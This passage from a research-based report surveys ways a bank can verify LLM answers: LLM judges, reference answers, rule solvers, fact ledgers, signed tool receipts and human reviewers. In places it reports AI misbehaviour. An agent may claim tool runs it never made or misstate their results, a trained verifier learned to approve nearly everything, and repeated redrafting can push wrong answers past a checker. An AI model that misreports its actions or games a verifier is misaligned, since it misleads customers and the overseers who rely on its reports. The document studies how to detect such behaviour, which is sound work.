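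Song found more benefit in a test of document and code review. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), he planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that, according to his logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did better partly because its reviews overlapped less. Both reviewers caught 41% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% for the two Claude reviews.

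However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer from another company, did no better than the model that wrote the work, so a bank that uses a small verifier without giving it a source might gain little. Song could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited, although he excluded the most doubtful run.

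Adding more judges is not a reliable fix either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the median verdict of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because it was chosen after the results were known. Still, of 84 errors that another decision model had made with high confidence, the median verdict repeated 73.

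A bank can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must have accepted the same false one. The bank could do the same with "there is a fee in the last 12 months" and "there is no fee in the last 12 months", as long as the loan terms settle whether there is a fee.

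On three of the datasets, after the adjustment for yes-answers, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted. It can't expose the rest, because two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one look just like two models that are right.

### Judges that don't know the answer

A judge may also approve a wrong answer because it can't answer the question itself. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this with 160 business and finance questions written by professionals. In one, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 a year later and $9,000 at the end. The expense for 2023 is nine months' share of the $21,000 total, or $7,875. A judge that confuses the expense with the cash paid that year would expect $3,000 and reject the correct figure.

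The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to these questions and 40 others on maths and reasoning. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

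| Judge | Reference answer supplied | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions the judge had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | An expert's | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | An expert's | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.31 | 0.08 |
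| Qwen 2.5 7B | Its own | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | An expert's | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Without an expert's answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. Giving them one restored most of the lost agreement, and the small Qwen model with an expert's answer did better than GPT-4o without one. This is probably the best argument in this literature for a small verifier, but it depends on having the right answer available.

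These judges are now old, and GPT-4o got only 68% of the finance questions right. A 2026 model would get more questions right, so the second column would apply to fewer of them, but there is less reason to think it would judge the remaining ones well.

Each finance question and its expert answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify, so a bank could prepare such answers for its 200 most common questions in about 200 hours. It could save some time by having experts check answers that a model has drafted. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with an expert's. The checking is necessary because models make mistakes in reference answers too. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 that GPT-4 had written for an established benchmark, 15 had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

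For everything else, the bank has to supply source passages. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without it and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source was far better than the best one without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

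In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't give a figure. The reply looked like sensible caution, and a judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

A judge also tends to rate answers generously when it has nothing to compare them against. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run.

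Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always improve its checks. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. On news summaries, giving the judge the article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed most of that gain, presumably because the judge flagged acceptable differences between the two summaries. A reference answer is useful when a question has a single right answer, such as the size of a fee, but to check a summary of a customer's file, the bank should give the judge only the file.

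### Preference for familiar text

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that language models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it when they act as judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later work tied this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it. A judge from another company may therefore have a milder form of this bias.

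When a model approves its own wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it prefers its own writing or is making the same mistake again. If a model tends to write that the early-repayment fee disappears in the last 12 months, it will probably also approve that claim, whoever wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly approved their own answers more often than other models' answers. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference answer or only its own, as one would expect if not knowing the answer were much of the cause. The gap was smaller when the judge had an expert's answer.

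*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no marked self-preference when judges had reference answers. Song's test also gives little sign of a large effect, since a single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by the model that wrote the work. In the HALLMARK test described earlier, however, GPT-5.1 caught fewer of its own fabricated citations than two other models did.

A bank that can't change its verifier's model family should therefore focus first on the evidence it gives the verifier. If it can choose, a different family is still a sensible default, because it usually costs nothing extra.

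### Is checking easier than writing?

Many people expect a verifier to work because checking an answer seems easier than writing one. For some tasks, checking is clearly easier. A proof may take years to find, but a program can check every step mechanically. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls such a program an oracle verifier, because anything it accepts is correct.

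It also holds for many claims about a document, once the system has found the right passage. The generator has to select the important facts and put them into words, while the verifier only has to compare a sentence with a few lines of text. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a small entailment model that linked each claim to its evidence found 92.7% of the errors in text written from a source. An LLM judge found 91.5% and raised more false alarms. But the small model's balanced accuracy was only 52% on summaries that heavily reworded their source.

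Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when the check means doing the work again. To check whether $7,875 is right, the judge has to calculate the lease expense. If it can't do that, seeing the answer hardly helps, as the low kappas in the table show. Judging completeness is also hard. To confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important, the verifier must read the whole document and identify what is important, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

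Checking each reasoning step can help, because a single step is easier to test than a final result. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that takes about 25 milliseconds per check and needs no second language model. It found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model that wrote them. But it can reject a step that is valid only under the problem's assumptions. Finding an error also helps only if the model can correct it.

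These limits also affect how much human checking a judge can replace when the bank measures error rates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half. A bank that would otherwise need 750 would still need at least 375.

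### Wrong sources and missing facts

A verifier will approve an answer that repeats an outdated fee schedule, because the schedule supports the answer. A verifier from another model family would do the same, because it would read the same schedule.

Even a verifier that caught every unsupported claim would miss the errors caused by outdated documents. In the earlier example, 500 of the assistant's 10,000 answers were wrong. If outdated documents caused 100 of those errors and the verifier caught 80% of the other 400, it would catch 320 of the 500, or 64%. The remaining 180 wrong answers would reach customers.

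Slightly wrong references are particularly harmful. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges expert answers that people had edited to contain a mistake, the average kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 when judges had no reference and 0.50 when they had an answer to a different question. Most judges can ignore an irrelevant text, but a nearly correct one leads them to reject correct answers. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

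Irrelevant documents also make the generator less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested two models on questions with different amounts of material, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 95% correctly with all the relevant material, 45% with none and only 20% with irrelevant material. A bad search can therefore cause the generator to make a mistake and leave the verifier without the evidence to catch it.

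The best remedy is for someone at the bank to own each document, date it and withdraw the old version when the terms change. A separate search for the verifier can help when the right document exists but the first search missed it. If each search misses it 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when the misses are unrelated and 5.5% of the time when their correlation is 0.5. Two searches of the same index with similar wording will probably be closer to the second figure, so the verifier's search should use different wording or a different search method.

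An omission can mislead a customer even when every document is current. If the assistant tells the borrower only "Yes, you can pay off your loan early" and leaves out the fee, the verifier approves the answer because the passage supports every word. The borrower then learns about the fee when the bank charges her.

Even an LLM judge that detects an omission may not rate it as serious. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that never cited the provision that decided the case, an exception for people who act in good faith. Three LLM judges identified the missing citation but still rated the reasoning acceptable. One human examiner gave the answer minimal credit because of the omission, while the other accepted it because the provision was implicit in the reasoning. Whether an omission is material is partly a matter of judgement,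 so the bank needs to decide in advance which facts an answer must contain.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a bank could adapt. The verifier checks whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web, such as booking a flight. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores the list in one go tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the criteria against them.

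Two older verifiers wrongly approved at least 22% and 45% of failed tasks, while the new one from Rosset and colleagues wrongly approved between 1% and 8%. They attribute the improvement to their verifier's design, but it also used a newer model than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

For the loan question, the list might require the answer to say whether early repayment is possible, what it costs and when the cost changes. The one-line answer would then fail two of the three. Someone should review the lists for common questions, because Rosset and colleagues found that models often add requirements that nobody asked for. The list also can't catch the omission of a fact that is missing from both the question and the retrieved passages, such as a special offer that waives the fee this month.

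### Redrafting until the verifier approves

Having the generator write new drafts until the verifier approves one is dangerous for questions that the generator usually gets wrong. A bank may be tempted to do this because a held answer costs money.

Suppose 90% of the drafts for a question are wrong, and the verifier catches 80% of wrong drafts but also rejects 10% of right ones. Of 1,000 drafts, it approves 180 of the 900 wrong ones and 90 of the 100 right ones, so two-thirds of the approved drafts are wrong. Redrafting until one is approved leaves that proportion unchanged, and the customer eventually gets one of those answers instead of being passed to a member of staff.

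A bank can easily overlook the damage in its overall figures. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 questions are ordinary and 50 are hard, like the question above, and that 1% of drafts on the ordinary questions are wrong. For the table, suppose also that each draft and each verdict is independent of the last.

| Drafts allowed | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
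| 1 | 862 | 11 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 962 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 979 | 22 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 990 | 29 | 2.9% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% |

The second draft releases about 100 more answers, of which 7 are wrong. Most of the 100 answer ordinary questions that had set off a false alarm. The questions left after that are mostly hard, and all the later drafts together release only 38 more answers, nearly half of them wrong.

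Further drafts change little if they all repeat the same mistake and the verifier always gives the same verdict on it. But telling the model to try something different may produce a new mistake that the verifier doesn't catch.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect in programming. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in one benchmark, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find faulty programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these programs, and some produced so many that no number of attempts would have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

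They then gave each correct program one point and deducted between zero and eight points for each faulty one that passed. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model and a large deduction it could be zero. The bank's hard question shows why, since only one approved answer in three is right. Releasing an approved answer is worthwhile on average only if an error does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good, and few errors about loan fees are that minor.

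A much better verifier would solve the problem, but it would have to catch about 99.5% of wrong answers for 95% of the approved answers to the hard question to be right. An oracle would have no such limit, and its false alarms would only add time.

The feedback a generator receives between drafts also matters. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints in its instructions. This rose to 90% when the model revised them using an exact list of the failures, and to 87% when it was told only to revise. With feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it fell to 70%, and each further round lowered it again. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered it nearly as much. By the same logic, a verifier that sees the customer's question but not the loan terms shouldn't advise the generator.

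A cap of two drafts looks reasonable in the bank's example, although the right number depends on the bank's mix of questions and how serious an error would be. The cap should cover every draft the system generates for a question, including those for re-ranking, and the bank should measure how often the second draft is wrong. If that rate is close to the error rate on hard questions, one draft is enough.

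### Teaching the generator to abstain

If the generator declines questions it would probably get wrong, the verifier sees fewer bad drafts. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia et al., 2026) trains models to do this with a method called VeriFY. The model answers a question, writes a second question that tests the answer from another angle, answers that, then answers the first question again. If its two answers to the first question conflict, it abstains. The training leaves out the wrong answers so that the model learns to check its answers without learning the mistakes.

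On a set of trivia questions, this cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% of questions to 9.7%, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. An older method, which trains a model to refuse questions it previously got wrong, cut wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced right answers to 64.3%. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, whose wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 10.1% while its right answers fell from 79.9% to 75.0%.

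The method relies on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. Altinisik and colleagues tested the method on short factual questions, which are simpler than questions about loan terms.

Even so, abstention could help a good deal alongside a cap. If the bank's generator declined 40 of the 50 hard questions and none of the ordinary ones, the bank would release about 944 answers using two drafts per question, 5 of them wrong. The residual error rate would fall from 1.8% to 0.6%. Staff would have to answer about 56 questions, counting both abstentions and held drafts, which is 19 more than if the generator had attempted everything.

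## What can be checked by calculation and rules instead of a second model?

A bank can check many financial claims without a second model. A program can look up a company's revenue, a payment date or a lender's name in the filing, and it can recalculate a total, a margin or a growth rate. It can also check that the figures in the accounts agree with each other: the divisions' sales should add up to the total, and assets should equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. These checks cost little to run and give the same result every time. In the record-extraction benchmark that InfoQ described, fixed rules and lookups did better than paid models.

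### Looking up and recomputing a figure

Suppose a company's revenue was $480 million in 2024 and $540 million in 2025, and a model summarising its annual report writes that revenue "rose 11.1% to $540 million". The correct increase is

(540 − 480) ÷ 480 = 12.5%

The model divided the $60 million increase by the new revenue of $540 million instead of the old revenue of $480 million, so it got 11.1% rather than 12.5%. A look-up can confirm the $540 million but can't check the percentage, because the report contains neither 11.1% nor 12.5%. Recalculating the percentage reveals the error. The smallest verifiers would probably miss it, since HHEM and FactCG did no better than guessing on questions about company filings.

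A program can easily calculate a percentage change in revenue, but it needs the right two figures. An annual report may give revenue for three years and five divisions, in thousands in one table and in millions in another. Usually a language model has to work out which numbers a claim refers to, and it can get that wrong. The program also needs a tolerance for rounding, so that "about 13%" passes.

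### Storing facts in a ledger

*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes VeNRA, a system that limits how much of this work a language model does. Before anyone asks a question, VeNRA turns the filings into a ledger. Each entry has separate fields for company, measure, value, unit, scale and period, along with the exact words in the filing that support it.

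VeNRA uses ordinary code to read tables, because language models often misread rows and columns. For facts in prose, a language model proposes an entry with a quotation, and a program searches for the quotation in the source. If there is no exact match, the program searches for the number alone, and if that fails, for a passage containing more than 55% of the quotation's words. If all three searches fail, VeNRA leaves the entry out of its calculations.

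A second test catches real numbers with invented labels. It rejects an entry if fewer than 30% of the words in the measure's name appear in the source passage, ignoring common words such as "net" and "total". This test is fairly weak because it doesn't check whether the passage uses those words to describe the number. Across 899 passages, the filter rejected 754 of the 2,541 facts the model proposed.

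The ledger also separates actual figures from limits and formulas. If a loan agreement sets the interest rate at a market rate plus 2.25%, VeNRA stores the formula as text and leaves the number field empty. Otherwise a later calculation might treat 2.25% as the whole rate.

VeNRA retrieves the entries and passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes a short Python program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. For the revenue question, the program would subtract the 2024 entry from the 2025 entry and divide the difference by the 2024 entry. The computer runs the program, and another model states the result in a sentence that cites the ledger.

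Agand tested the new search and the code-writing separately and together on questions from three financial benchmarks.

| Search | How the model calculates | Answers exactly right | Answers with an unsupported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | In its written reasoning | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| VeNRA | In its written reasoning | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary | In code | 40.4% | 1.8% |
| VeNRA | In code | 49.1% | 1.2% |

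The better search didn't help on its own. It found more of the right evidence but nearly doubled the length of the prompt, and the model more often failed to produce a usable answer. With code, the same evidence raised the share of exactly right answers by almost nine percentage points.

The drop in unsupported figures from 4.1% to 1.2% is less certain than it looks. Judging from the paper's other counts, there were about 171 questions, so the number of answers with unsupported figures fell from seven to two. If the two systems were equally good and the nine errors fell between them at random, a given system would have two or fewer about 9% of the time.

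The 1.2% is also a narrow measure, since half of the full system's answers were not exactly right. In 40 cases the system failed to find the evidence, and in 13 it confused similar items, such as two versions of operating income. A figure from the wrong line of the accounts still appears in the filing, so it presumably doesn't count as unsupported, but it would mislead a loan officer just as badly.

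### Auditing the code

A program can calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. If the model's code used the company's 2023 revenue of $450 million instead of the 2024 figure, it would report a rise of 20%, and rerunning it would give the same result. VeNRA therefore includes a 3-billion-parameter verifier, the Sentinel, which takes the question, the source text, the code and the proposed answer. The first word it outputs is its verdict, which is "Found", "Fake" or "General" (for general financial knowledge that needs no source).

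In training, the Sentinel wrote its verdict before its explanation. In use, the system stops it after the first word, which takes about 0.14 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for up to 150 tokens of reasoning. ThinknCheck, the small fact-checker, did much better when it wrote a rationale before its verdict. The Sentinel may need this less, because the computer has already done the arithmetic and the Sentinel is instructed to check only the inputs and the logic. But Agand compared reasoning with instant verdicts only for the untrained base model, so reasoning first might still make the trained Sentinel more accurate.

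Putting a one-word verdict before about 150 tokens of explanation meant that the verdict accounted for less than 1% of the score the model was trained to improve. The model learned to write fluent explanations and approve nearly everything. Agand fixed this mainly by giving the "Found" and "Fake" verdicts 50 times the weight of other words.

The training errors came from altering correct records from five public collections, including the PHANTOM set by Ji and colleagues. A program made four kinds of change:

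- It replaced an input in the code with another number from the source, reran the code and updated the answer. The 20% revenue rise is an error of this kind, with sound logic and a wrong input.
- It replaced a figure in the answer with its neighbour in the table, so that the answer gave the wrong year or the wrong measure.
- It changed the year in the question, or swapped the source for an unrelated document.
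- It changed millions to billions, or one company's name to another's.

These are plausible mistakes for a system that reads tables, probably more plausible than wrong answers a language model invents on request. Another model checked each altered record, because a random change can produce a true statement. Agand also put each record and its altered copies in the same set, either training or test, so that the Sentinel couldn't score well by memorizing the original.

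On 228 test pairs, the Sentinel classified both the correct answer and its altered version correctly 93.0% of the time. It caught 83.6% of errors that didn't come from deliberate alteration, and it wrongly flagged 18.5% of correct answers from unaltered records. False alarms were much less common in the test pairs, where the 93.0% result means it flagged at most 7% of correct answers. The higher rate is probably the better guide for a bank. At those rates, a gate that held back flagged answers would cut a 5% error rate to about 1.0% among the answers it released, but it would hold back 22% of all answers.

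Agand also reports that the Sentinel beat much larger models, but the comparison used only 46 pairs. The Sentinel got 42 right and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the others, got 37. Unlike the other models, the Sentinel had trained on the same four kinds of alteration, and half of the others had to answer in a single word. Agand tested the ledger system and the Sentinel separately, so we don't know how many errors would remain with both in use. Agand works at FactAI Lab, the firm that built VeNRA, and a test by someone else on a bank's own documents would be more convincing.

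### Testing an answer against written rules

Some financial claims depend on rules more than on figures, such as who qualifies for a mortgage. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks for these. A language model first translates a policy document into variables and logical rules, which the bank's staff can review. The loan terms from the earlier example would become something like this:

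- If 12 months or fewer are left, the fee is 0.5% of the amount repaid early.
- If more than 12 months are left, the fee is 1% of the amount repaid early.

When the assistant drafts an answer, language models also translate it into premises and a conclusion. The false claim that there is no fee in the last 12 months becomes the premise "12 months or fewer are left" and the conclusion "the fee is 0%". A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then finds that the conclusion contradicts the first rule, and the service returns "invalid" along with that rule.

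If the assistant had said only that the fee is 1%, the service should return "satisfiable", meaning the claim may be true or false depending on facts the answer leaves out. The service also gives an example of each case, perhaps a loan with 20 months left and one with eight. These examples can reveal an omission, but the service would still accept "Yes, you can pay off your loan early" as valid, because it follows from the terms whatever the fee is.

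A solver is most useful when rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a pensioner with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season. With her full discount, admission costs $35.75 including tax, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. But the park sells credits at a reduced price, and if she uses them the total comes to $35.34, even though her discount shrinks. The solver found this combination, while two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

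### What "99% accuracy" covers

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service with the figure in its title, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated it. The figure probably refers to a measure that An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

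In the main test, the service made 1,689 decisions and approved 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and the service came fairly close to approving nothing. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, which left its overall accuracy at 42.4%.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approved answers that were wrong |
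|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Three LLM judges, all in agreement | 5.4% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 84.4% | 17.0% |

The last column is the residual error rate, which is far above 1% even for the AWS service because a third of the test answers were wrong. If the same rates held for the bank's 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, the service would approve about 1,430, including 9 wrong ones. That is a residual error rate of 0.6%, half that of the verifier in the earlier example, which released 8,650 answers. A bank that already has staff to answer most questions might accept far fewer approved answers in return for the lower error rate, but a busy help desk couldn't.

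An and colleagues argue that an unapproved answer is not a failure, since a model can revise it using the solver's explanation. On the policies of six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Some of the newly approved answers may be wrong, but a separate test offers some reassurance. It included 14 questions that the source couldn't answer. After up to ten rewrites, the service approved an answer to one of them, while three LLM judges unanimously approved answers to nine and a single judge approved answers to all 14.

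The test errors came from mechanically editing correct answers, for example by removing a condition, so they may differ from the errors models make. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a live customer chat.

### Errors in translation

The solver's logic is reliable, but its guarantee covers only the logical versions of the policy and the answer. A language model translates both into logic and can get either translation wrong.

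An airline's refund policy, for example, denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The translation produced two rules that contradict each other for those passengers, so the service rejected a correct answer. Other sentences were unclear even to people, such as one that offers refunds for delays of at least five hours without saying whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim.

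The main test used rules that nobody had reviewed. After people spent several hours correcting the airline's rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from two. The improvement is clear, but the test was very small, and the reviewers had seen some of the test cases while making corrections.

To reduce errors in translating the answer, the service has three language models translate it and by default requires all three to agree. This raised soundness from 98.4% to 99.4% but cut the share of correct answers it approved from 28.0% to 14.9%. As described in the last section, the three models can also agree because they misread a sentence in the same way.

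Each variable has a written description, such as "months left on the loan", which the models use to match words to variables. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that refines unclear descriptions and another that works out how to change a policy so that it passes the customer's tests. A bank that uses the second tool should hold some tests back from it, or the results will show only how well the rules fit the cases the bank supplied.

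*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes checking a translation from prose into logic by translating the result back into prose and then into logic again. If the two logical versions aren't equivalent, at least one of the translations is wrong. If they are equivalent, the first translation is probably faithful, although a misreading repeated at each step could go undetected.

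A policy may have no variable for a fact that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may approve the statement. The service also only reports its findings, so the bank has to build the step that blocks or releases an answer.

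### Comparing an agent's statements with its records

An AI agent can run tools, such as a search of a customer's transactions, and then misreport what happened. It may also describe a search it never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that checks such statements against a record of each tool run.

Each time a language model uses a tool, the program that runs the tool writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and key facts such as names and prices. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one. The model then has to label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it, or mark the claim as an inference.

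Suppose a bank's agent tells a customer that it found three payments to a shop. The system flags the number if the receipt for its search records five, and a missing receipt means the agent never ran the search.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones, in four languages. It flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response.

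| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Tool run that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, and their rates average 87%. The system missed some invented tool runs even though a receipt either exists or doesn't, presumably because a program still had to interpret the model's prose and labels. Between 8% and 15% of responses lacked the required labels, depending on the model, and Chinese number formats caused some misreadings.

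Receipts can't reveal a mistake in the tool's own data. In responses the system rated "fully verified", 98.7% of claims were correct, and most of the errors came from tools that returned wrong information. The bank's outdated fee schedule would cause the same problem.

The revenue summary shows how a receipt differs from the other checks. A model that uses a calculator tool could go wrong in at least three ways.

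| Claim | What went wrong | Recomputing with the bank's own formula and inputs | Auditing the code, as the Sentinel does | Comparing with the calculator's receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 11.1% | The model divided by 2025 revenue | Catches it | Should catch it | Misses it |
| Revenue rose 20% | The model used 2023 revenue | Catches it | Should catch it | Misses it |
| Revenue rose 15.2% | The model miscopied the calculator's 12.5% | Catches it | May miss it | Catches it |

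The receipt matches the first two claims because the calculator ran exactly the calculation the model gave it. The Sentinel may miss the third because it is instructed to assume that the code produces the claimed answer. Recomputing catches all three, but only if the bank has written the formula and its program picks the right years. That is practical for common measures such as growth rates and profit margins, but nobody can write a formula for every question.

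### Claims with no right answer to compute

Now suppose the summary gets the number right and adds a reason: "Revenue rose 12.5%, a sign of strong demand." Recomputing confirms the percentage but doesn't test the explanation. Revenue may have risen because the company raised its prices or bought a competitor. A verifier model or a person has to interpret the annual report to judge whether it supports the explanation.

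These checks also don't test whether a reply is relevant. The AWS service ignores text unrelated to the policy and can't detect off-topic replies. If a customer asks how to pay off her loan and the assistant correctly explains the fee for a new one, every figure may pass. None of these checks will flag a reply that is accurate but rude to a customer in arrears.

Suitability is even harder to check. An assistant might advise the customer to clear her loan with £4,000 of savings and calculate the fee and the interest saved correctly, but this may be bad advice if those are her only savings. Some parts of suitability can become rules, such as a minimum she should keep in reserve, but someone has to choose the minimum and decide when an exception makes sense. AWS itself warns that automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement.

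A statement can follow logically from the source and still mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives several examples. If a tariff will certainly rise, then "it is possible that the tariff will rise" is true, but most readers will conclude that the tariff might not rise. Similarly, an assistant could tell the borrower that she may have to pay a fee when the loan terms make the fee certain.

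Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what a reader would probably infer from a statement, then checking each inference by logic. For the borrower, the list might include "I might not have to pay a fee", which the loan terms contradict. They haven't tested the idea, and it still depends on a language model, which could omit the inference that matters or add one that no customer would draw.

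## When must a person check too, and what do financial supervisors require?

An answer can pass every automatic check and still be bad advice, so some answers need a person's judgement. But people miss errors too, and an automatic checker changes how carefully they read. Financial supervisors mostly let a bank decide how to divide the checking between people and software, but hold the bank responsible for the result.

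### Do people catch more errors with a checker?

People catch more errors on average with a checker's help, but they also tend to repeat its mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true. They were right 59% of the time with only the claim, 74% with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, and 73% with passages from a search. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. The passages did not cause this drop, which is a good reason to show a bank's reviewer the loan terms before the verifier's verdict.

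In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had people review code with a model trained to criticise it. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The human reviewers therefore mainly removed false alarms, which is useful but does little about the errors a verifier misses.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 45% correctly.

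Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. Both groups could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases, but one group was given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, and the other scored 85%.

These tasks differ from reviewing a chatbot's replies, and the models in the older studies are out of date. The pattern is still worrying for a bank, because a reviewer adds most when the verifier is wrong, which is also when it is most likely to mislead her. In a survey of 200 UK executives by the software company Confluent, 70% said they second-guess their own judgement when AI disagrees, according to Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI*. Second-guessing themselves may be wise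 when the AI is usually right, but it weakens a review that depends on people overruling the AI.

Some managers already check one AI with another informally. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes research by the consumer-research company GWI, which found that 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. Among the consequences, 35% reported customer complaints and 26% financial losses, though the article calls the 26% "more than half", evidently a slip. The figures don't compare leaders who used a second AI with leaders who didn't, so they can't show whether cross-checking prevented mistakes.

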